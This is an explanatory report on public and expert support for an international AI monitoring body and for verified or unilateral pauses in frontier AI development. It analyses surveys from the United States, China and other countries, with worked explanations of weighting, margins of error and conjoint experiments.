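# Public and expert support for an international AI monitoring body and for a verified pause in AI development

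## What is being proposed, and how are opinions about it measured?

Most of the world's strongest AI systems come from a few companies in the United States and China, and each is trying to build the next one before its rivals do. Some scientists, campaigners, legislators and company leaders think this race has become dangerous. They fear that people will use advanced AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, that it will upset the balance of power between states, or that humans will lose control of it. The fear of losing control is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, though definitions vary in ways that matter.

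These people also want different things. Some want an international agency to monitor AI development. Others want rival countries to open their laboratories to each other or to stop development together. Still others want their own country to stop first and negotiate afterwards. A respondent who tells a pollster that AI should "slow down" could support any of these proposals, so it helps to separate them before looking at percentages.

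### Watching, inspecting, stopping

An international monitoring body is an organisation of several states that would oversee advanced AI development. Its staff would set safety standards, study what the newest models can do and, in stronger versions of the proposal, visit the sites where companies build them. It is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and polices civilian nuclear energy. Such a body would not require AI development to stop, and it would have no built-in end date.

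Mutual inspection is a narrower proposal, in which rival countries let each other, or a joint team, check their AI laboratories and data centres, the warehouses of specialised chips on which companies train and run their models. In September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, called for something close to this, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The inspections would continue for as long as the agreement lasted. They would not halt AI development by themselves, but would let each side believe the other's promises. An agreement's political prospects can depend on that confidence, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Inspectors could start visiting data centres at once if governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms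 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which also considers chips that report their own location.

Under a verified pause, several countries would stop developing more powerful AI at the same time, and each could check that the others had stopped. Companies would typically stop training new models above a certain size, while the public could keep using existing ones. Inspectors would track AI chips and how they were being used. The pause would last until a fixed date or until governments agreed that the danger had passed.

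A unilateral pause is a halt by one country or company whatever the others do. The government or the company decides what stops, does its own checking and chooses when to resume. That makes it the quickest to start, since no rival has to agree, and also the easiest to attack. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. (They favour a halt. Their complaint is that one country's halt is too little.)

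A ban prohibits building a class of AI, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. It can be national or international, so a question about a "ban" may leave unclear whether it would bind China. A slowdown lets development continue at a reduced pace.

The line between a slowdown and a pause is blurry. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a government cap on the computing power used to train a model would not pause AI, even if it were set below the level developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers would need only 1/27 as much after three years. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore restricts research as well as computing,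 which they concede is controversial.

### From a six-month pause to a bill in Congress

The call for a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The proposal resembles a verified pause, but the letter does not provide for inspectors or name any country.

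A week later, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. The FAQs also conceded that some signatories did not fully agree with the letter, and that someone had maliciously added false names. The letter's page shows 31,810 signatures, but we can't tell from that count what share of experts agreed.

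In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement, this time calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. In the terms used here the proposal is a ban with conditions, and the news site Transformer also called it a ban in its headline, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes a prominent signatory who disagreed, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium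 in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Survey respondents who read the statement quickly will probably also disagree about whether it is a ban.

The statement left open who would enforce the prohibition and how. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, supplied an answer in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The draft sorts training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use:

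- Above 10²⁴ operations, the coalition would prohibit the run. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need the coalition's approval, and its inspectors would monitor the run.
- Below 10²², developers could do as they liked.

To make the halt verifiable, the draft would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip; 16 cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The halt could last decades, ending when, for instance, researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The draft combines a verified pause, mutual inspection and a monitoring body, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does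 not yet exist. Finke, working from a similar design, prefers to start with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for restarting.

OpenAI has asked for much less, and none of its descriptions of a global body includes a halt in AI development. At a summit in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. In May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said it would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. He suggested building it by linking the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with similar institutes abroad, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Altman's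 version in July, which SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised, was a monitoring body in the form of a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, assess risks and reward countries that followed the rules by sharing the technology with them.

Also in July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. The group wants the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely", as quoted in Axios' *First look*. Semafor described the same plan as a "temporary pause" of frontier research. Each phrase fairly describes part of a complicated plan, but pollsters who asked about a "verified slowdown" would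 be asking a different question from those who asked about a "temporary pause".

In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the threat to humanity, and within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all said that development needed to slow. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counted the four biggest laboratories as endorsing a slower pace. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that the slowdown they had in mind depended on companies cooperating and, to an extent, on government regulation. Later that month, Trump told the United Nations that he still opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

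On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The bill would also direct American officials to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not wait for them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to this. In the terms set out above, the bill combines a unilateral pause with a national ban and seeks an international ban later.

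What a proposal would cover depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Cappelletti's report on the bill has only "exceeds". The October 2025 statement requires a system to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and Scher and colleagues require it to be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system that only equalled humans would meet the definition in the sponsors' summary but not the others.

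### Reading a poll

How well a poll of a thousand or so people represents the views of millions depends a good deal on how the pollster recruited them. For a probability panel, pollsters select people at random from the population, often from a list of home addresses, so that everyone on the list has a known chance of being invited. For an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, commonly for small payments, and the pollster later adjusts the results to make the group resemble the population. Opt-in panels are cheap and fast, but volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways nobody has measured. People who sign up for online surveys are at least comfortable online, for example, which could well affect their views on AI.

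The adjustment is called weighting, and both kinds of panel need it. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 100 people under 30, but census figures imply it should contain 200. The pollster counts each young respondent as two people and each of the other 900 as about 0.89 of a person. This corrects the age balance but makes the result less precise, because it depends more on the 100 young respondents, and an unusual answer from one of them counts double. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 900, so the 1,000 interviews give the precision of an unweighted sample of 900.

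Real weights, which correct for education, race, region and past vote as well as age, can cost far more. The margin of error makes this visible. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% confidence level and for an answer near 50%, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.98 / √n.

With 1,007 respondents, the margin of error is 0.98 / √1,007, or about 3.1 percentage points. A pollster who interviews 1,007 people may correctly report a margin of 4.2 points instead, because weighting the responses can reduce the effective sample size. Here it falls by nearly half, to n = (0.98 / 0.042)², or about 540. If 54% of respondents support a pause, a margin of 3.1 points gives a plausible range of roughly 51% to 57%, which is entirely above half. With a margin of 4.2 points, the range starts just below 50%, and the poll no longer quite supports the headline "most Americans".

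A poll's margin of error covers only the chance error from random sampling. It does not include errors caused by leading questions or by people refusing to take part. An opt-in panel is not a random sample, so its margin also assumes that weighting has corrected for selection bias.

The format of a question also affects how much support a poll finds. With an agree/disagree item, respondents accept or reject a single statement, such as "Countries should pause the development of advanced AI." This format tends to raise agreement because some people are inclined to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, particularly on subjects they have thought little about. A forced-choice item avoids this problem by having respondents pick between stated alternatives, such as pausing until AI is safe or pressing on to stay ahead of China. But the pollster chooses the alternatives, so a person who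 wants inspections without a pause may find no answer that fits.

Readers also need to see a poll's separate answers, not only the combined total. With the October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute released a poll in which, by its account, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe. Transformer, whose publisher takes donations from the institute, reported that 30% said it should never be developed and 34% said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Those are different policies, and the larger group would allow the technology under conditions. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to include everyone except the 5% who favoured unregulated development, so it does not show that 95% chose to stop a race.

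To measure how much wording affects answers, researchers run a split-sample experiment. They randomly divide respondents into groups and give each group a different version of the question. One version might ask about a pause by the United States, and another about a pause by the United States and China together. Because the groups are random, any difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. The difference has to be fairly large to be distinguished from chance, since splitting 1,007 people in half gives a margin of error of about 6 points on the gap between the halves, and more than 8 if weighting has cut the effective sample as in the example above.

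In a conjoint experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between two invented treaties. A computer randomly selects each treaty's features: which countries sign, who inspects, how long the pause lasts and what happens to violators. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much more often respondents choose a treaty when, for example, China signs it. The method suits this subject because proposals combine several features. It is a poor guide to overall support, because in the basic design a respondent who dislikes both treaties still has to pick one.

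## Do Americans want an international body to watch over AI?

Most Americans want somebody to monitor the most powerful AI systems. It is much less clear who they want to do it, partly because pollsters have rarely described the kind of agency that OpenAI and others have proposed. The survey most favourable to international oversight comes from RAND, an American research organisation that works mainly on defence and public policy.

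### The RAND survey

RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through the American Life Panel, a standing pool of respondents, and weighted the answers to match census figures on sex, age, race, education and income. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes the results.

RAND asked respondents to rate, out of 10, how important it was that "the most capable AI systems", meaning those that rival or exceed human abilities, "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". About 78% chose 6 or higher, and 48% chose 10. This is strong support for a rather vague idea. RAND's two examples of a responsible entity were the US government and a non-profit organisation, neither of which is international. RAND also mentioned no cost, and few people will call safety monitoring unimportant when it appears to be free.

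RAND then turned to who should be in charge. As increasingly capable AI systems are developed, it asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents picked one answer from a list in random order:

- a foreign government
- a multinational partnership
- a public-private partnership
- private firms
- the US government
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of the people who chose another answer picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues conclude that many Americans regard "multiparty and international bodies as trusted providers of effective AI oversight". They call the results striking because the same respondents had said American leadership in AI was very important.

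"Many" may be right, but the result is weaker than it sounds, partly because only one of the two partnerships is international. In a public-private partnership, as the paper describes it, a government and its technology companies might run powerful models together, which could happen entirely inside the United States. Adding the two together therefore produces a majority for sharing control with someone, but not necessarily with other countries.

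It is also a majority of a reduced group, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Call the share who answered "none of the above" N. Since that was the commonest answer, neither partnership can have beaten it, so the two together got at most 2N. They also got more than half of the remaining respondents, or more than (1 − N)/2. Both can be true only if N is above one fifth. Suppose it was 30%. The two partnerships could then make up "more than half" of the rest with 36% of the whole sample between them, perhaps 18% each. (The 30% is invented for the example. The one fifth follows from what the paper reports.)

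Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. This is plausible, because the list had no "not sure" option. But some respondents presumably meant that they would not trust any of these organisations with advanced AI.

The larger problem is the phrase "manage and operate", which describes running AI rather than monitoring it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors but does not run them. A multinational partnership that managed and operated AI would be more like CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states pay for and govern jointly. Someone who wanted companies to keep running their models, with an international agency checking on them, might well have answered "private firms". Someone else might have taken "multinational partnership" to mean a joint venture of big companies, since the option did not mention governments. Sargent and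 colleagues chose the wording deliberately, reasoning that the public finds it easier to think about who runs AI than about how its governance is structured. They are probably right, but the wording means the survey could overstate or understate support for a monitoring body, and we can't tell which from the answers.

### Who chose a multinational partnership?

The survey is more informative about who leaned towards each option. Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit regression, which takes one answer as a baseline, here "none of the above", and estimates how each characteristic of a respondent changes the odds of choosing another answer instead. The odds are the chance of that answer divided by the chance of the baseline. The characteristics were sex, age group, household income, and the respondent's ratings of how important monitoring was, how important American leadership in AI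 was, and how worrying Chinese leadership would be. Each estimate holds the other characteristics fixed.

For the importance of monitoring, the coefficient on a multinational partnership is 0.208. Coefficients in this model are natural logarithms of odds, so to read one we raise e, about 2.718, to that power:

e^0.208 ≈ 1.23.

Each extra point on the importance rating therefore multiplies the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 1.23. Suppose a group of similar people rated monitoring at 5, and one chose the partnership for every two who chose "none of the above", which gives odds of 0.5. For otherwise identical people, the model predicts odds of about 0.62 at a rating of 6 and about 1.4 at a rating of 10 (0.5 × e^(5 × 0.208)), or seven people for the partnership to every five for "none of the above".

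People who care more about monitoring are more drawn to both a multinational arrangement (coefficient 0.208) and the US government (0.111). The difference between the coefficients is 0.097, and e^0.097 is about 1.10, so each additional point of importance given to monitoring raises the odds of choosing the multinational option over the US government by about 10%. This effect is modest and could be due to chance, since the paper tests each coefficient only against "none of the above". Support for private firms fell as the importance of monitoring rose.

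Concern about China worked in the opposite direction. Asked how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI, 72% of respondents chose 6 or higher out of 10, and 38% chose 10. Each additional point raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14%, and the odds of choosing private firms by about 11%. The coefficient for a multinational partnership was −0.046, too small to distinguish from zero. Worry about China thus drew people towards American institutions without clearly putting them off a multinational partnership. Someone who rated their concern at 10 had about two and a half times the odds of preferring the US government to a multinational partnership as a similar person who rated it at 5.

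This makes the headline finding less surprising. The public as a whole can value American leadership and also give many answers in favour of partnerships, while the people most worried about China are the ones who want Americans in charge. Sargent and colleagues suggest that wider tensions with China may need attention before Americans will accept governance by foreign or international institutions. More familiarity with AI is unlikely to help. In a companion report on the same survey, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), people who knew AI applications better cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China, so the worry seems to be about China in general.

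Answers also varied with income. Compared with respondents from households earning under $25,000, those from households earning $50,000 or more had over twice the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". They were also more likely to choose a public-private partnership. Perhaps poorer respondents more often had no opinion or trusted fewer of the organisations on the list. The regression can't separate these explanations, because both would lead respondents to choose "none of the above".

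### Three questions, three different answers

Three other polls have approached the subject differently. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of companies, surveyed an online, non-probability sample of 1,000 adults on 18 August (*People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults by text message and online panel for the Future of Life Institute, which released the poll alongside its superintelligence statement in October 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

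| Survey | What respondents decided | The international option | What else they could answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Whether they support or oppose the policy | The US "working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI" | Oppose; not sure | 55% support, 26% oppose, 19% not sure |
| Just Capital | Who should be responsible for monitoring AI safety | "An international board of industry experts" | A federal agency similar to the FDA; an industry coalition; an industry association overseen by Congress; a congressional committee; not sure | 13% chose it; 23% chose the federal agency |
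| Bryson Gillette | "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI" | International scientific organisations | National regulators, independent scientific organisations and technology companies, among others | Ranked first |

Supporters and opponents of international oversight could both quote this table accurately to show either that most Americans want it or that about one in eight do.

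Much of the gap comes from the difference between accepting an option and choosing it first. The 55% would go along with shared standards, while the 13% prefer an international board to every other overseer on a list that included the FDA, the federal agency that approves new drugs. A respondent who wanted an American agency in charge, but was happy for it to work with an international one, would count as a supporter only in the first poll. With six answers available, an even split would have given each about 17%, so 13% is low but doesn't amount to a rejection.

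The rest has to do with who would sit on the body. Just Capital offered a board of "industry experts", which sounds like AI companies supervising one another across borders. That is a long way from an organisation of states with its own inspectors, and anyone who distrusts the companies had a reason to pass over it. (People who use AI every day were more comfortable with industry oversight in general. Some 29% of them chose the industry coalition, against 18% of all respondents.)

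The Future of Life Institute's option included scientists, whom Americans like more than international bodies. In a much bigger survey by the AI company Anthropic (2026), the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 43% named independent experts, 20% international bodies, 20% the federal government and 15% AI companies. If the word "international" had been what attracted people in the Future of Life Institute's poll, we would expect international bodies to rank above the federal government in Anthropic's, so the word "scientific" was more likely the main attraction.

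The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts national government agencies "a very close second" and reports that around half of adults chose international or independent scientific organisations.

The ranking also varied with how much people knew about AI. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on sixteen questions about what AI can already do. The best-informed quarter ranked international scientific organisations first, while the least-informed 15% ranked technology companies first. The middle 61% ranked international scientific organisations first for "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts, but national regulators first for "superhuman" AI.

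Respondents had also read descriptions of both kinds of AI. They read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of extreme risks. The description also mentioned enormous benefits. Reading this may have increased support for oversight of AI companies, but we can't tell by how much without a comparison group that had not read it.

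RAND's "none of the above" answer probably combined people who were unsure with people who trusted no one. One in five of Just Capital's respondents chose "not sure" when given that option. When Bryson Gillette asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety, one in five said no one.

### Standards with allies

Of the three results, the AI Policy Institute's 55% deserves the most weight, because respondents read an argument against the policy before answering. They read that opponents think international agreements could constrain American AI development, give foreign governments influence over US companies and slow progress while China continues without restrictions. Supporters think that cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control cross national borders, and that coordinating with allies would keep companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. More than twice as many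 people supported the policy as opposed it. The poll's margin of error is 4.2 points, so the low end of the plausible range is just above half.

The policy is mild, consisting of shared safety standards "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety". Respondents may have taken that to mean something like nuclear inspectors or something like pilots' licences. The question did not mention an agency or laboratory inspections, and it mentioned China only as an adversary outside the agreement.

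Even so, the international item did worse than similar national ones. In the same poll and the same format, with arguments on both sides, 65% supported a formal American safety review of advanced models before release and 19% opposed it. Another 64% supported restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) charts fifteen measures by party, and coordination with allies is the least popular of them in both, with 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in favour. Independents were the keenest, at 60%. A later heading in the report announces that every oversight measure tested clears 65% among Republicans, but the chart under it leaves this one out. (The sample had only about 340 Republicans, so their 49% could be a few points off in either direction.)

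Gallup found a similar preference for working with friendly countries. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 42% of adults wanted the United States to advance its AI technology with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries. Another 19% preferred a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% preferred to work alone. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the broad coalition, by 58% to 30%. But the question was about developing AI together. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which is consistent with wanting to work with allies if those allies help America stay ahead. People would have to accept more than cooperation with friendly countries to support a monitoring body that includes China, which OpenAI said in May 2026 that it would support.

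### What happens when America gives up some control

An international body with real powers would take some decisions away from the United States. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 Americans online between 29 January and 4 February 2026. Respondents rated each principle by itself and then with trade-offs attached. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026).

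Fathom's *AI Governance* shows where that 47% came from. When the question mentioned no trade-off, 83% of respondents supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental tasks), until its risks were better understood. Respondents were almost evenly split on international coordination to manage the slowdown, and support fell further when the question made the loss of control explicit. A multi-country experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes a more general version of the same trade-off, asking whether one's country should work with others on global problems even at a cost to its sovereignty.

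Fathom also asked people to choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control of its own path in AI. 49% chose coordination and 41% chose control. More people chose coordination here than accepted it when it meant giving up some control, probably because respondents rating a proposal can reject the loss of control without choosing an alternative, whereas the only alternative in the forced choice was for the United States to act alone. The 47% or 49% seems a better guide to support for a loose forum that sets standards, while 34% may be closer to support for an agency that could overrule an American company.

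Republicans were the only group in Fathom's survey that preferred national control. This fits with a June 2026 finding by the Pew Research Center (2026) that 54% of Republicans, but only 34% of Democrats, considered it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

A poll can't show whether voters want an international body if it doesn't list one among the answers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports one such poll, by Fox News, which asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI. The technology industry got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, while about one in ten wanted no regulation.

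No American poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked directly whether an international agency should inspect AI laboratories, or whether Americans would let Chinese inspectors into their data centres in return for access to China's. The closest question comes from a University of Maryland study, in which 74% favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. This suggests that the idea of an international enforcement agency does not by itself put off most Americans, but a respondent could support such a ban without wanting foreign officials inside an American company.

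## Do people in other countries, including China, prefer international oversight?

People in most of the countries surveyed prefer international oversight, but only slightly, and the exceptions are China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI. The best evidence comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment that Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists at two Swedish universities, ran in December 2025 and published in July 2026. The survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults through its online panels, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants had to weigh international rules against national ones while other features of the rules also varied, whereas the American polls described so far mostly asked about international oversight by itself or as one name on a list.

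### How the experiment worked

Lundgren and Tallberg used the conjoint method described in the first section, with pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features, and a computer picked one of two versions of each at random:

- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
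- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

In an introduction, respondents read that international rules were ones many countries had agreed on. They then chose between two proposals and rated each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They did this for nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before the pairs on each field, they read a few sentences on AI's promise and dangers there. The text on warfare mentioned attack drones and missile systems that operate with little or no human oversight.

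The main results are marginal means. The marginal mean of a feature is the share of all proposals with that feature that respondents chose. Here is an invented respondent who has judged four pairs:

| Pair | First proposal | Second proposal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety, government, international | Innovation, firms, national | First |
| 2 | Innovation, government, international | Safety, government, national | Second |
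| 3 | Safety, firms, international | Safety, government, national | First |
| 4 | Innovation, firms, international | Innovation, government, international | Second |

This person chose three of the five international proposals they saw, so the marginal mean for "international" is 3/5, or 60%. They chose one of the three national proposals, which gives 33%. They may have picked the national proposal in pair 2 only because it was the one that aimed at safety, and four choices are too few to tell. Over thousands of pairs, the computer assigns the safety aim to national proposals as often as to international ones, so the effect of safety cancels out and the remaining gap is due to whether the rules are national or international.

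Across all seven countries, the marginal mean was about 51.5% for international rules and 48.5% for national ones, a gap of 2.9 points. The preference for governments over technology firms was about the same size. The preference for safety over innovation was roughly four times as large, at 12.5 points (about 56% to 44%).

These gaps are smaller than they would be if every pair had offered a real choice. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals were international or both were national, as in pair 4 above. Respondents then had to choose one and reject the other, so these pairs pull the marginal mean towards 50%. If p is the share who chose the international proposal when the other one was national, then

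51.5 = 0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × p,

which makes p about 52.6. When people had to choose between international and national rules, in other words, the international side won by roughly 53 to 47. (The same sum for safety against innovation gives 61 to 39.)

The preference for international proposals is still weak. Respondents picked the proposal shown first 56% of the time, so being shown first helped a proposal more than being international did. The order was random, so this doesn't distort the results, but it suggests that many people didn't care much either way. When respondents rated the proposals on a seven-point scale, being international added only 0.06 of a point, while aiming at safety added 0.22. Even the least popular combination, national rules that companies write to promote innovation, averaged about 4.5, which is above the midpoint and suggests that most people would accept most of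 these proposals.

### Differences between countries

The appendix to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* gives separate estimates for each country. In the table below, a positive number in the second column means respondents preferred international rules, and the range next to it is the 95% confidence interval. The last column combines the estimates to show how often respondents would choose international safety rules written by governments over a randomly drawn alternative.

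| Country | International over national (points) | Range | Safety over innovation (points) | Would choose international safety rules written by governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7.0 | 3.9 to 10.1 | 14.2 | 59% |
| India | 5.4 | 2.6 to 8.2 | 3.0 | 55% |
| Brazil | 4.6 | 3.0 to 6.2 | 9.3 | 56% |
| Germany | 4.2 | 2.9 to 5.5 | 21.0 | 65% |
| United Kingdom | 3.4 | 0.5 to 6.2 | 22.2 | 65% |
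| United States | 0.4 | −0.9 to 1.7 | 16.8 | 60% |
| China | −4.0 | −5.4 to −2.7 | 1.3 | 54% |

Respondents in five countries preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans showed no clear preference. The American estimate is precise enough to rule out an average preference of more than about two points in either direction, but Americans could still hold opposing preferences that cancel out. Across the whole sample, respondents who wanted their country to help solve global problems even if it had to give up some sovereignty clearly preferred international rules, while the rest had almost no preference.

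Chinese respondents cared most about having governments rather than companies write the rules, a preference of more than 10 points. Their preference for safety was small enough to be due to chance, as was that of Indian respondents. When these preferences are combined, Chinese respondents would choose international safety rules written by governments only slightly more often than not, in 54% of cases, compared with 58% for the same rules at the national level. For Americans, both figures are about 60%. The experiment therefore suggests that many people in China and the United States would find a monitoring body set up by governments for safety acceptable.

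Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that China and the United States stand apart because citizens of the two dominant AI powers have less to gain from international rules, and they point to similar patterns in opinion on trade and the environment. This is plausible, but two countries are limited evidence. Trust in government doesn't explain the pattern well, though Chinese respondents may trust their own government more. Most people in India are also confident that their government will use AI in the public interest, according to University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), yet Indian respondents in the experiment still preferred international rules. Half or more of Americans lack that confidence, so trust wouldn't explain the American result either.

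Respondents with a degree, a high income and a professional or managerial job were not significantly more supportive of international rules than those with none of these. Left-right ideology also made little difference, whereas in the American polls Republicans and Democrats differed on international cooperation.

### Workplaces, policing and war

The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, but not frontier AI laboratories. The preference for international rules was 2.2 points for workplaces, 1.6 for policing and 5.0 for warfare. Warfare is probably the closest of the three to what a monitoring body would oversee, because one country's military AI can harm another, so people might want international rules for superintelligence even more. But Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for warfare and Americans showed no significant preference, so the extra support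 did not come from the countries with the strongest AI companies.

International rules could also mean a treaty that nobody enforces or an agency with inspectors, and the question did not specify which countries would take part. An American who pictured an agreement with Britain and Japan was answering a different question from one who pictured an agreement with China.

Only 61% of respondents passed an attention check, and in India fewer than half did. The check was hard, because people had to read to the end of a long question about news sources to find an instruction to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". The results were slightly stronger among those who passed, so carelessness probably made the preferences look weaker rather than creating them. The preference for international rules also grew during the survey, from about 2 points in the first field a respondent considered to about 5 in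 the last. Perhaps people needed a few rounds to notice the feature, but either way, most of them don't seem to have held a firm opinion on it before the survey.

Online panels are less representative in some countries than in others. Only 5% of the Indian sample had little schooling, so Dynata weighted those people heavily, counting some of them as 17 respondents each. By the formula given earlier, the 2,060 Indian interviews have an effective sample size of only about 300, and South Africa's is about the same. Weighting reduced the effective size of the Chinese and American samples only slightly. South Africa and India's position at the top of the table is therefore less certain than it looks, but the contrast between China and Germany is reliable.

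### People agree with international law, and with everything else

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG got much higher numbers when they surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They asked about several possible regulators of AI systems, one at a time, and 76% of people agreed with "international law and regulation", while 9% disagreed. It was the most popular answer in most countries, and agreement ranged from 60% to 86% by country.

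The other answers were popular too, with 69% agreeing with regulation by their own government or existing regulators and 65% with regulation by the industry itself. People could agree with all of them, and many evidently did. India's results show how easily people agree in this format. Only 48% of Indians said that AI regulation was needed, yet at least 60% agreed that international law should regulate AI, so at least 12% must have agreed with the second statement but not the first. They may have meant that if anyone regulates AI, it should be done internationally, or they may just have been agreeable.

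The questions were also about particular uses of AI and did not mention laboratories or how countries would enforce the law. Most respondents had little to compare such a law with, because 83% knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country.

This helps reconcile the study with the conjoint experiment. In every country, including China and the United States, at least 60% of people accept international law on AI. When they have to choose between international and national rules, the majority for international rules almost disappears, and in China most people prefer national rules. The 76% figure is a fair measure of how few people object to the principle, but weak evidence of what they would give up for it.

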